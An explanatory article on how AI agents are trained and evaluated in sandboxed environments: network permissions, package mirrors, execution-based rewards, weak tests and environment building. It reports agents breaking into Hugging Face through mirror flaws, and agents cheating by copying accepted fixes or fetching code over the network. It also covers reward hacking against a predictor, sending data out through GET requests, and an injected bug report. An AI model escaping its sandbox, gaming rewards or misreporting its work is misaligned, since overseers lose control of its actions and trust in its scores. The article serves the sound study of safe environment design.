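# Why AI agents are trained and tested with live tools, code execution and network access

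## Agent environments and the kinds of access they give

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps, using tools such as a command line (shell), a web browser or an interface to another program. Developers train and test agents in environments. An environment consists of a task, the tools, the state of the computer the agent works on, and a rule for scoring the result. An episode is one attempt by one agent at one task, from start to score.

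Environments differ in how far the agent's actions can reach. Some keep everything the agent does inside a closed container, while others let it download software, read websites, or act on services with real users. Live access means a connection through which an agent's actions reach systems or people outside the environment. Its forms differ so much that a good argument for one may not justify another.

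### How an episode runs

Harbor, a framework for building and running agent tasks, stores each task as a folder. According to Harbor's *Task Structure*, the folder holds a written instruction, a specification for the computer the agent will use, a test script and, optionally, a worked solution.

At the start of an episode, a controlling program called the harness builds a fresh sandbox from the recipe. The sandbox is an isolated container or virtual machine where the agent's commands run. The model receives the instruction and a description of its tools, and replies with a command. The harness runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model replies with its next command. This repeats until the agent stops or time runs out. The harness then copies the tests into the sandbox and runs them. The test script writes a number to a file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure.

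The model can run outside the sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a design in which the program that runs the test also stays outside and sends each command the model requests into the sandbox. The model can therefore run on a remote server while the sandbox has no network connection.

A sound score depends on what changed in the environment, because an agent's account of its own work may be false. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight booking. The transcript, the full record of the episode, may end with the agent saying it booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the test database contains a reservation.

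In an evaluation, testers record the score and do not change the model. They usually run each task several times because a model's output varies between runs. In training, the score is used as a reward. According to Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program uses the scored attempts to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that successful strategies become more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning. Some of its algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if all the attempts fail or all succeed. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A reward is called verifiable when a fixed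 check, such as a set of tests, computes it without relying on a person's or model's opinion.

The same task can be used for both training and testing. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, documents a training library that starts a Harbor sandbox, passes the instruction to the model, runs the model's tool calls inside the sandbox and reads the reward once at the end. Training generates more tool calls. If the model attempts a task 128 times and calls an outside service ten times per attempt, that service receives 1,280 requests for a single task, and a training run contains many tasks.

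Episodes also have to begin from the same state. OpenEnv, another framework, starts each episode with a reset command and then takes one step command per action, according to its documentation, *Simulation vs Production Mode*. A reset affects only what the harness controls, so it can rebuild a container but cannot recall a sent email or cancel a purchase.

### Five permissions

The term "live access" often covers five different permissions: running code, installing packages, reading the web, writing to outside services, and dealing with real people or money. A designer can grant each of these without granting the next one on the list.

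An agent doesn't need network access to run code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, runs its tests on a platform called Hawk. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a Hawk sandbox can by default reach only the other containers in its own task and an internal name service. An agent there can still write a program, run it and correct it.

Packages can be installed without a browser and before the agent starts work, so the agent itself needs no connection to install them. A package is a bundle of code that other programs build on. Developers download packages by name from public stores called package registries, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes how Codex, the company's coding product, can download packages through set-up scripts that run with full internet access. The agent then takes over with the internet off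 by default. OpenAI also makes stored secrets, such as passwords, available only during set-up.

Read-only access to the web is harder to arrange, though a rough version is common. Every web request uses a method, such as GET, which retrieves a page, or POST, which sends data for the site to act on. Both Codex and Hawk can restrict an agent to GET and two similar methods. Hawk makes an exception so that an agent can copy code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, but cannot send changes back. As METR points out, the rule limits the method but not what data a page's address can contain or what a site does when it receives a GET request. For example, an agent could send out a password by putting it in the address of a page it requests.

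Writing to outside services includes posting a comment, uploading a file and changing a record in somebody else's database. Hawk can limit this access with rules that name a host and the permitted methods and paths. A tester could therefore let an agent change one practice project on a code-hosting site and nothing else there, without giving it any means of payment.

Testers use stand-ins for people and money. Anthropic describes tests in which a second language model plays the customer, and a refund can be an entry in a test system. The boundary between writing to services and dealing with people is probably the least clear of those between kinds of access, because most services involve people. For example, a comment on a public software project goes to the volunteer who maintains it.

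Permissions can also change during an episode. Harbor's *Network Policy* lists three modes (full access, named hosts only, no network), and a task's author can set the mode separately for the environment, the agent's run and the scoring. The author might install a coding agent with full network access, then allow connections only to the company that runs the model. Harbor does not run the attempt if the machine cannot enforce the requested mode.

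### OpenAI's research containers before July 2026

In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes the system it had been using to train and test models. Each run had its own isolated container with a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI wanted to give the agent a usable computer and control its network access separately. That access varied with the dataset or workload. OpenAI intended some work to run without internet or tools, while other work required limited browsing or packages. UK AISI's sandboxing protocol makes a similar division and has separate ratings for the tools a model has, the protection of the host computer, and the network.

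OpenAI's containers got packages from internal mirrors. A package mirror is a server inside the organisation that fetches packages from public registries and stores them, so sandboxes do not have to contact the registries themselves. One of OpenAI's mirrors was Artifactory, a JFrog product. OpenAI says it used mirrors to reduce direct outside access and make operation more reliable. Access to the mirror was granted separately from internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes disabling the internet for some tasks and granting access to Artifactory so that models could install certain packages.

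For browsing, some workloads used a service called WebCache, which OpenAI describes as a centrally controlled route to the internet, though its name might suggest an offline store of pages.

OpenAI was concerned about uncontrolled outbound traffic, contact with prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into what a model did on the network. The needs it names, browsing and package access, don't require an agent to post or buy anything, so in principle the design kept the permissions separate. Its weak point was the mirror, because a mirror that fetches packages from public registries has its own outside connections, and agents permitted to use it can send traffic out through it. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, flaws in Artifactory became their main way to the public internet.

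### Substitutes for the live internet

Between an open connection and none at all there is a range of substitutes. From the most live to the least, they are:

- Open internet: the sandbox can contact any public address.
- Approved list of sites: the sandbox can contact certain named addresses and no others. GitHub puts its Copilot coding agent behind such a list by default, with entries that let the agent download the packages a program depends on.
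- Package mirror: the sandbox can contact the internal package server, and gets its software there.
- Cached web: the agent can search and read a stored collection of web pages without contacting the sites.
- Replica site: a working copy of a website or application runs inside the environment with its own data. Barber and Denain mention copies of Airbnb, Slack and Excel.
- Simulated tool: a language model, or a program that imitates the real service, writes the replies to the agent's requests.
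- Fixed transcript: the environment holds a recording of earlier replies, or of a whole earlier episode, and nothing the agent does can alter it. Barber and Denain report that laboratories reuse successful episodes as examples for a model to imitate.

In software engineering, a mock is a stand-in that returns prepared answers in place of a real service. The term can also loosely cover replicas, simulations and recordings. Fidelity is how closely an environment behaves like the real system.

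The order is approximate. A mirror replaces only the package registry, and a cached web replaces only live web pages, so neither can replace a service that the program has to call. Designers can combine these options, such as a package mirror and a replica of one website.

### One bug at each level

Suppose a small Python program gets tomorrow's forecast from an online weather service and prints it. The program crashes for some towns because the service leaves out the rainfall figure when no rain is forecast, and the code doesn't handle a missing figure. An agent receives the code, a user's complaint and an instruction to fix the bug. Its score depends on tests that it cannot see.

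With open internet access, the agent can work much as a programmer would. It can install a missing library, request forecasts for a dozen towns, notice that something is missing from the replies for dry towns, check the service's documentation and correct the program. But several things can go wrong. If the project is public, the agent may find the published fix and copy it; one researcher told Barber and Denain that a model might cheat by searching for the solution. A bug report may contain hostile instructions, as in OpenAI's example of a report asking the reader to run a script that sends the programmer's latest change note to an attacker's server. A badly written loop may flood the weather company with requests, at the company's expense. If the tests call the real service, the score is also unreliable, because the broken program passes on days when rain is forecast for every town in the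 tests.

An approved list might contain the weather service, its documentation and PyPI. Without the search engine, the agent loses most chances of copying the fix, but it can still reproduce the crash. It can also still flood the service with requests or send data to a host on the list. METR gives the example of an upload to a package index. A list that is too short blocks legitimate work, and OpenAI concedes that finding the right domains can take trial and error.

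With only a package mirror, the agent can install the library and start the program, but every call to the weather service fails. The agent may read the code carefully and guess, by luck, that a figure could be missing. It may just as easily mistake the failed connection for the bug and rewrite code that worked. The weather company receives no traffic unless the agent finds a way to reach the internet through the mirror.

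A cached copy of the web would add the documentation. If a stored page describes the rainfall figure as optional, the agent can find its answer without any outside contact. If the page predates the service's current format, the agent may write a correction for replies the service no longer sends. Carelessly collected pages may also include the published fix.

A replica of the weather service, running in a neighbouring container, lets the agent experiment again, because it can make a call, change the program and repeat the call with the same weather. If the packages are in storage too, the environment is hermetic, meaning that it depends only on declared, stored inputs. A run then needs no outside service, and anyone can repeat it. However, the replica's accuracy depends on what its builder knew about the service. A builder unaware of the missing figure would supply rainfall for every town,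 so the program would never crash and the agent could not reproduce the complaint. Poor copies are a practical problem, and one laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain about a large number of useless environments with buggy websites.

A tool simulated by a language model can return an answer for any town, even one nobody prepared data for. But the model may write a zero where the real service leaves a value blank, or leave the value blank in one reply and fill it in the next. From inside the sandbox, the agent cannot be sure whether the real service behaves the same way.

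A fixed transcript might hold the service's replies for three towns on one day. If one of those towns was dry, the replies are enough to find the bug, but the transcript has no reply to a request for a fourth town. If the developer instead trains the model on a recording of a whole successful episode, the model learns to imitate one good repair. It takes no actions of its own during this training, so it can't harm anyone, but the recording also doesn't show it what a different repair would have done.

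When a recording or a bad simulation produces a weaker agent or a misleading score, the developer bears the harm. Open access can also harm the weather company, the maintainers of public software and anyone whose data the agent comes across, none of whom agreed to take part. Designers may still want broad access because, according to UK AISI, it is hard to predict which tools a model will need in a long task. That is a reason to offer many tools, but it does not settle whether the tools must be live. Fixing the weather bug requires running code, perhaps installing one package, and seeing one reply for a dry town, but not writing to anyone's service. Other tasks may well need more access, and for each one designers have to consider which reasons justify which permissions and who would bear the risk.

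## Rewards computed by running code

An agent has to run code to fix the weather bug. Scoring the fix also requires running code, which is one argument for putting a working computer into a training environment. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and reading a program's text does not, in general, settle whether the program behaves correctly. Running tests on the program takes little effort and gives consistent results, so a coding environment should contain a real interpreter, the program that executes code.

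There are too many attempts for people to score. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which the model makes eight attempts at each of 16 tasks before every weight update. Over 250 updates, it makes 32,000 attempts of up to 100 turns each.

Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as required. A good reader may still be able to judge an ordinary ten-line fix, because the theorem's "every possible program" includes very odd ones. Tests don't escape the theorem either, since each one checks only the inputs its author chose. For everyday code, the practical question is how often a reader gets it wrong. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained models to read a program and some newly written tests, and to predict whether the tests would run, whether they would exercise more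 of the code, and whether they would catch more deliberately planted faults. The average F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.69. A developer could use such a model to sort candidate tests quickly, but running the tests measures all three outcomes directly.

Running tests takes fewer resources than human review, but *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) still calls it an important efficiency bottleneck in training agents. Liu and colleagues, however, kept 252 sandboxes running at once on the spare capacity of the machine that trained their model. Tests give the same patch the same verdict every time only if they don't depend on the date, chance or an outside service.

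### From tests to a reward

Much of the research on coding agents uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues (bug reports and change requests) from 12 public Python projects. Each task includes a set of tests and a reference patch, which is the patch the project's developers accepted. An agent's score is the percentage of tasks for which its patch passes the tests.

Some tests, called fail-to-pass tests, fail on the original program and must pass after the repair. The others, called pass-to-pass tests, already pass and must keep passing. For the weather program, a fail-to-pass test would request the forecast for a dry town, which crashes the original. A pass-to-pass test would check that the program still prints the right rainfall for a wet town. Without the wet-town test, an agent could earn the reward by making the program print "no rain" for every town.

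*SWE-Master* (2026) uses a common rule that sets the reward to 1 if the patch passes every test in both groups and 0 otherwise. This rule gives no credit for partial progress or for work the agent doesn't submit. Early in training, the *SWE-Master* agent sometimes kept writing and rewriting its own tests until the attempt hit a limit, and so earned 0. About 24.3% of these unfinished attempts had already fixed the bug.

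A training program then has to turn the rewards into changes to the model. A popular method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. It computes an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

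If the scorer wrongly passes one of the six failing attempts, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.484. The wrong attempt's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, while that of the two correct attempts falls from +1.73 to +1.29, so training reinforces all three equally.

### Execution rewards since 2022

Rewards computed by running code predate today's agents. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes CodeRL (2022) as an early system for writing short programs. CodeRL combined test results, penalizing some kinds of failure more than others, with a critic, a second model trained to estimate how well an attempt is going. RLEF (2024) let the model revise its program over several turns after seeing the results of running it. SWE-Gym (2024) applied the same kind of reward to issues in whole software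 projects.

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song et al., 2026) lists later scores on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Gym offered about 2,400 tasks from 11 projects, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate successful attempts reached 20.6%. R2E-Gym (2025) had about 4,600 tasks, and a model of the same size reached 34.4%. DeepSWE (2025) used reinforcement learning and reached 42.2%. The starting models had also improved over this period, so better training doesn't explain the whole rise.

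In 2026, Liu and colleagues got better results with a much smaller model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B. They trained it on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks without altering the issues or the tests. The agent had two tools, one for shell commands and one for replacing text in files. Its score on 483 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 47.4% to 62.0%.

Trials by Liu and colleagues also showed that tests alone don't make a sound reward. In one existing training recipe, the software returned a hint after a malformed tool call and let the attempt continue. If the attempt then succeeded, the reward reinforced all of it, including the malformed call, and performance collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks. Liu and colleagues instead ended such attempts immediately and gave them a reward of 0.

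Developers can generate tests when a project has no suitable ones. *CodeMidas* (2026) uses GRPO with rewards from running generated tests, and no reward model (a model that scores attempts).

Running code can also supply rewards for tasks that aren't about programming. *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) takes programming exercises with known solutions and splits the solutions into small functions, which become the agent's tools. In one exercise, the agent must find the number closest to a target in a sorted list. It can't see the list and has to call a tool that reveals the value at one position at a time. The reward is 1 if the submitted answer matches the original program's output. After filtering, the collection held about 13,000 environments. Training in them raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score by 8.7 points on τ-Bench, a separate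 test of tool use in customer service. The tools are ordinary functions that run on the developer's own server and don't rely on any outside service.

### Wrong patches that pass

Scoring errors mislead training most on hard tasks, where few attempts are correct. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and 100 are right. A judge that accepts 90% of the right attempts and 10% of the wrong ones will reward 90 of each, so half the rewards are mistaken. If 500 attempts had been right, the same judge would have rewarded 450 right ones and 50 wrong ones, and only a tenth of the rewards would have been mistaken.

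The same arithmetic applies to tests, because tests also give wrong results. A project's developers usually write tests to confirm one particular fix, not to anticipate every wrong one. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Django was passing a database password to another program that requires text, and the reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test only used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They failed once Yu and colleagues added a test with a password that wasn't text.

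Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for about half of SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote tests for code near the patch that the original tests never reached. It also wrote plausible but wrong patches, and then further tests to reject them. The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents. All had passed the original tests, but 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new ones. The agent then in first place dropped to fifth, as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

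Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from one agent, in which 12.75% were wrong but still passed. It also cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. The three percentages come from different agents and methods, so they don't show that the problem is growing.

Stronger tests can also wrongly reject a good patch because it differs from the reference. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the *SWE-ABS* team inspected all 500 tasks before its main evaluation and found 53 where a new test was tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch. The team revised or removed those tests. The figure of one in five still depends on the remaining tests being fair.

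Weak tests can reward wrong code during training. Liu and colleagues started with 21,099 tasks from three public collections and kept the 17,861 that passed the usual check, which requires the tests to fail on the buggy program and pass with the reference patch. They then had an agent write plausible but wrong patches from the issue text and scored them with the scorer they used in training. A wrong patch earned the full reward on 5,351 of the remaining tasks, about 30%.

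They repaired most of these test suites and trained two copies of the model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stronger tests. The copy trained with the stronger tests reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates, while the other never got above 55.5% in 350. During training, the copy with the original tests appeared to be ahead. By update 250 it had apparently mastered 40.9% of its tasks, against 29.0% for the other copy, but some of that mastery was presumably false. Most of the paper's comparisons rest on a single training run each, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the design isolates the effect of the tests well because nothing else differed.

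These results count against careless tests more than against execution, since the remedy in each case was to run more tests.

### Scores that don't require running the patch

Some researchers have trained coding agents without running the patch to score it, which challenges the claim that execution is necessary. The simplest approach, used in *SWE-RL* (2025), rewards the model from 0 to 1 according to how similar the text of its patch is to the reference patch. A stricter version gave 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Its average reward was still about zero at the end of training because the model almost never reproduced the reference exactly. Sun and colleagues list the 70-billion-parameter model trained on similarity at 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified. That is close to DeepSWE's 42.2%, although the two projects used different models and methods.

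So a text comparison can teach a model something about repair, but it rewards resemblance to the reference patch. Suppose the reference patch for the weather program checks for a missing rainfall figure before printing. An agent that sets the figure to zero when the program reads the reply may have fixed the bug equally well but would score low, while an agent that copied the reference with a typo that breaks the program would score close to 1.

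R2E-Gym combines two kinds of verifier, one that runs tests and one that reads the attempt and estimates whether it succeeded. The second kind can distinguish between two patches that both pass the tests. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) cites R2E-Gym and DeepSWE as evidence that the combination improves the choice among several finished attempts. But a model that chooses well may still be a poor source of rewards. In an early experiment, Shum and colleagues compared two reward models that were almost equally good at choosing, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. When the models were used to supply rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The model that failed was worse at separating right attempts from wrong ones in general, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well.

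SWE-RM is a reward model that reads the whole attempt without running any code and returns a score between 0 and 1. Shum and colleagues report that adding it to execution-based training raised the result on SWE-bench Verified from 51.8% with tests alone to 54.8%. This doesn't show that reading an attempt works better than running it, because both setups used tests. In the combined reward, a patch that passes the tests receives 1 plus the model's score. A finished patch that fails receives only the model's score, and an unfinished attempt receives the score minus 0.5. A passing patch therefore never receives less than a failing one, and the reward model mainly ranks attempts within each group.

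Shum and colleagues also trained an agent on the reward model's scores alone. It improved faster at first and then levelled off below the combined version, which they put down to errors in the unverified scores. They tried all the trained agents on four other benchmarks as well, with these results in per cent:

| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
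|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reward model | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Reward model only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The middle two rows are too close to rank. On this evidence, a good reward model can roughly match tests of ordinary quality, and a bad one does serious harm. But Shum and colleagues used execution to train the good one. They collected over 400,000 attempts, ran fail-to-pass tests to label them as right or wrong, and trained on about 100,000. The agents could also run commands in a sandbox while they worked, so "execution-free" describes only the scoring.

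In *SWE-World*, Sun and colleagues went further and removed the containers from the training loop. A simple sandbox handles reading and editing files. When the agent tries to run the project's code, a language model predicts the output. When the agent submits its patch, another model predicts the test report and then a pass or a fail. Both predictors receive the reference patch, which is hidden from the agent. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score rose from 6.2% to 52.0% after it was trained to imitate successful attempts, and to 55.0% after reinforcement learning. The researchers could also use projects whose software they had never managed to build, and they gathered 16,600 tasks from 3,763 projects, far more projects than earlier collections covered.

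Predicted output worked about as well as real containers for producing examples to imitate. Sun and colleagues collected 5,700 attempts with each, and the resulting models scored 52.2% with predicted output and 51.4% with real containers. Predictions worked less well when an agent relied on them while solving tasks. An agent that solved 68.4% of tasks with real output solved 60.2% with output from the best predictor.

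The predicted rewards are the weakest part. The larger reward predictor agreed with real tests 77.0% of the time, on a sample where somewhat more than half the attempts were right. Its published error figures imply that it accepted about 27% of the wrong attempts. If it kept the same error rates on tasks where only 10% of attempts were right, about three quarters of the attempts it rewarded would be wrong. In one training run with a predictor that judged attempts without reasoning first, the agent learned to submit short, invalid solutions that the predictor mistook for correct ones. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. It did not happen with the version that reasoned first.

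They also report 68.2% when the reward predictor picks the best of eight attempts. They say the predictor's input includes the reference patch and the tests. A programmer with a new bug has no reference patch, so the figure probably overstates how well the method would work in practice.

Like *SWE-RM*, the *SWE-World* predictors learned from real execution, using records of agents working in containers. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) also begins with real program runs, training models on written explanations of them so that the models can predict what their own code will do. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a model that imitates a computer terminal, given a description of the installed software and free disk space. The paper distinguishes training in that simulation from training on a running terminal. It is less clear how far such imitations can be trusted, since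 their accuracy has had surprisingly little scrutiny, as *EnvSimBench* (2026) notes.

Not every training reward requires running code. *SWE-RL* did without it, and a good predictor can replace many individual runs. But the predictors that replace execution most successfully depend on a large stock of earlier runs, and a developer has to run more code to check whether they are still right about unfamiliar programs. All these projects also measure their results by running code.

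### Running code while working on a task

The agent can also use the interpreter while it works, to try something, see an error and correct it before submitting an answer. This use doesn't depend on how the reward is computed, and it extends beyond programming.

*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents and instruction following. Each model answered the questions first directly and then with access to a container, a set-up called LLM-in-Sandbox. The container held Python, some scientific libraries, a shell and a file editor, and the models received no extra training for it.

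One instruction asked for three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. The model wrote a short script to count characters and find repeated words, and revised its sentences until they met the conditions. For industry reports of more than 100,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads), a model searched the files for relevant passages instead of reading the whole text. Token use on long documents fell by a factor of up to eight.

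The largest gain was in mathematics, where Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 26.0% to 41.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 60.3% to 74.7% on instruction following. But the small Qwen3-4B fell from 46.0% to 32.5% in mathematics, and MiniMax-M2 fell from 73.0% to 61.3% on instruction following. Cheng and colleagues write that strong models improved in every domain, but in their own results GPT-5 fell from 55.8% to 49.0% in biomedicine. An interpreter seems to help models that can use it well, on tasks that suit it.

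Weaker models can learn to use a sandbox. Cheng and colleagues trained models in one on general reading tasks, putting the background material in files so that the models had to look for it. Weaker models that had done worse with the sandbox then did substantially better with it, and they also improved when answering without it.

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from running code, because the sandbox also had internet access. In a chemistry task, a model installed Java and downloaded a library that converts the names of compounds into molecular structures. That download needed a connection, although other uses of the sandbox, such as counting characters, don't. Cheng and colleagues reworded the problems so that models couldn't look up the answers, and checked a sample of attempts by hand. They didn't report the same tests with the network off, which would be needed to separate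 the effect of running code from that of internet access.

### An interpreter without a connection

Computing rewards by running code requires a machine that can run the program and its tests, but doesn't by itself require connecting that machine to anyone else's.

Liu and colleagues show that training can work without outbound network access. Their longest runs blocked it in every sandbox, during both training and evaluation. Qwen3.5-4B still rose from 47.4% to 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified when trained on the tasks that passed their checks.

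They closed the connection because an agent could use it to cheat, which made the reward a less accurate measure of repair. In 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, they gave an agent the default set-up, with the network open and the project's full change history on disk. The agent solved 39 of the 60 tasks but cheated in 19 trials. In 17 it found the accepted fix in the history, and in 7 it fetched source code over the network (some trials involved both). With the history trimmed and the network closed, it solved 30 tasks, and the audit found no cheating.

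With the network off, even the reference patch failed the tests on a few SWE-bench Verified tasks. Liu and colleagues dropped these and some tasks with other defects, leaving 483 of the 500. Some programs need something from the network to run, and most need packages that have to be downloaded at some point. Any case for a connection has to start from those needs, because an interpreter is enough to compute the reward once everything the tests require is on the machine.

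## Why environments need to install software packages

Most programs need not only an interpreter but also packages that other people wrote, and those packages use further packages. All of these packages are the program's dependencies. Even a joke program can have many. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking ChatGPT to install a fun JavaScript package and demonstrate it. ChatGPT chose cowsay, which draws a cow in text characters, and the installation added 41 packages.

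### How a package manager chooses versions

A package manager, such as pip for Python or npm for JavaScript, downloads and installs packages. It starts from the program's list of requirements, which names packages and often gives a range of acceptable versions. It then looks up which versions exist in the registry and what each one requires. According to *Package Managers à la Carte* (2026), a formal study of this process, a valid selection must include the program itself, meet the requirements of everything in it, and contain at most one version of each package.

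Suppose the weather program needs a download library and a table-printing library. The download library works only with version 1 of a text-encoding library. The newest version of the table-printing library, version 5, needs version 2 of the encoding library, but version 4 of the table-printing library works with version 1. A package manager that tries version 5 first finds that the two libraries need different versions of the encoding library, so it has to go back and try version 4, which works.

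With hundreds of packages, the search for compatible versions can take a very long time. *Package Managers à la Carte* includes a proof that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed selection can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The proof turns 3-SAT, another hard problem, into an installation. In 3-SAT, one has to set variables to true or false so that every clause holds. A clause is a statement such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each variable becomes a package with two versions, "true" and "false". Each clause becomes a package with three versions, one for each way of satisfying it, and each version requires the matching version of a variable. The program requires every clause package. The rules allow only one version of each package, so no variable can be both true and false, and any valid installation gives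 a solution to the original problem. *Solving package dependencies* (2008) contains an earlier proof of the same result.

Dependencies in real projects are usually much easier to resolve than the worst case, but package managers take shortcuts. Most, including pip, use their own search methods instead of a general solver, according to *Conflict-aware Inference of Python Compatible Runtime Environments with Domain Knowledge Graph* (2022). Abate (2020) warns in *Dependency Solving Is Still Hard, but We Are Getting Better at It* that a package manager can fail to find a valid combination even though one exists. Whoever is installing the program then has to work out whether the versions really conflict.

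### Why old projects stop running

The outcome of an installation also depends on the date. If the weather program accepts any version of the table library, an installation in 2019 might select version 3 and one in 2026 might select version 5. If version 5 no longer has a function that the program calls, the installation succeeds but the program crashes. Developers can prevent this with a lock file, which records the exact version of every package, but not every project has one. Coding tasks are especially prone to this problem because many restore a project to its state before a past fix, when its developers were using the package versions of that time.

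Exact package versions may still not be enough. *DeployBench* (2026), a test in which agents install research code written years ago, points out that projects also depend on system libraries and graphics drivers. Old Java projects may need an old version of Java. *SetupX* (2026) sorts set-up failures into four groups: incompatible dependencies, missing build tools, incomplete or invalid installations, and checks that don't suit the project. An installation that finishes without an error is therefore weak evidence that the project works. *HerAgent* (Ye, 2026) proposes three levels of success, the highest of which requires the project's main program to run.

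A faulty installation also makes the reward inaccurate. If the tests can't start because a library is missing, every patch scores 0, even a correct one, and the model learns nothing from the task.

Installing packages is probably the most common reason to give a coding environment network access, because nearly every real project needs packages and far fewer need a particular website or outside service. OpenAI's settings for Codex fit this, since the only ready-made list of allowed sites is for downloading dependencies. Users who allow internet access can otherwise start from an empty list or the whole internet.

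### Installing before the episode starts

A developer can install the packages while building the environment, or let the agent install them during the episode. Large sets of coding tasks mostly use the first method. They store each environment as a Docker image, a saved set of files from which a harness can start any number of identical containers. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) builds each image from a base layer that many tasks share, then adds an environment layer and a layer with the project as it stood at the time of the task.

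*Speculative Forking* (2026) defines a finished set-up as a base image, a list of installation commands and a test script. The set-up counts as correct if the fail-to-pass tests give the expected results. In *Longtail-SWE* (2026), an agent reads the project's documentation, works out the commands, installs the dependencies and runs the existing tests. The pipeline then repeats the installation from scratch in a clean container, builds an image with everything in it, and runs the checks again inside that image. These repeats can expose an installation that worked only because of an unrecorded earlier step.

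Installing packages in advance means the agent in training doesn't need a network connection. But the agent that builds the environment usually needs one, and it runs thousands of projects' installation scripts, which nobody has read.

### Building thousands of environments

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) built environments for 128 Python projects. They gave an agent a copy of each project with nothing installed and told it to get the existing tests to pass. The agent usually found the installation command in the project's guide for contributors, ran it and then ran the tests. This took 17 steps on average and cost $0.72 per project. One researcher then reviewed every attempt, spending 3 to 20 minutes on each and about 18 hours in all, and gave up on 17 other projects. The team kept a project only if more than 80% of its tests passed.

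Those conditions were favourable because Yang and colleagues chose popular projects and installed the latest version of each. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) processed 21,692 projects in 20 languages without checking each one by hand. Its agent worked out the commands on a recent version of each project, and the pipeline reused them for that project's older tasks. Only about 20% of the projects succeeded with a single attempt.

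Giving an agent several attempts at set-up helps a lot. Badertdinov and colleagues tested several set-up methods on 103 tasks with human-written installation steps. Their best agent succeeded on 27.1% with one attempt and 62.7% with ten. A fixed procedure, in which a model read selected files, wrote the commands and revised them from the error logs, improved only from 12.1% to 15.7%. Being free to try things and look at the results seems to matter more than repetition. For the full collection, the team still allowed only one attempt per project to save money.

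Other studies also failed to build working environments for most of their candidates. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) reports success rates of 41% for Python, 27% for Java and 9.5% for C++, where the build tools are more complicated. The system in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) recovered working historical environments for 20% to 30% of projects. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several models and agent designs on 40 projects, and the best combination had a success rate of 37.7%. For *SWE-Compass* (2025), about 2% of the first automatic builds worked, and help from experts raised that to about 8%. These studies selected projects and counted successes differently, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods. Several of the studies also used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well do better.

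The language model was a small part of the cost for Badertdinov and colleagues. Running it on all 21,692 projects would have cost about $1,900 at commercial prices. Checking the candidate tasks took 583,809 image builds averaging 2.71 minutes each, or about 26,400 hours (three years) of machine time. This produced 32,079 tasks from 3,617 projects.

The storage needed depends mainly on whether tasks share images. The table combines figures from Yang and colleagues, Badertdinov and colleagues, and *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), and includes averages calculated from them.

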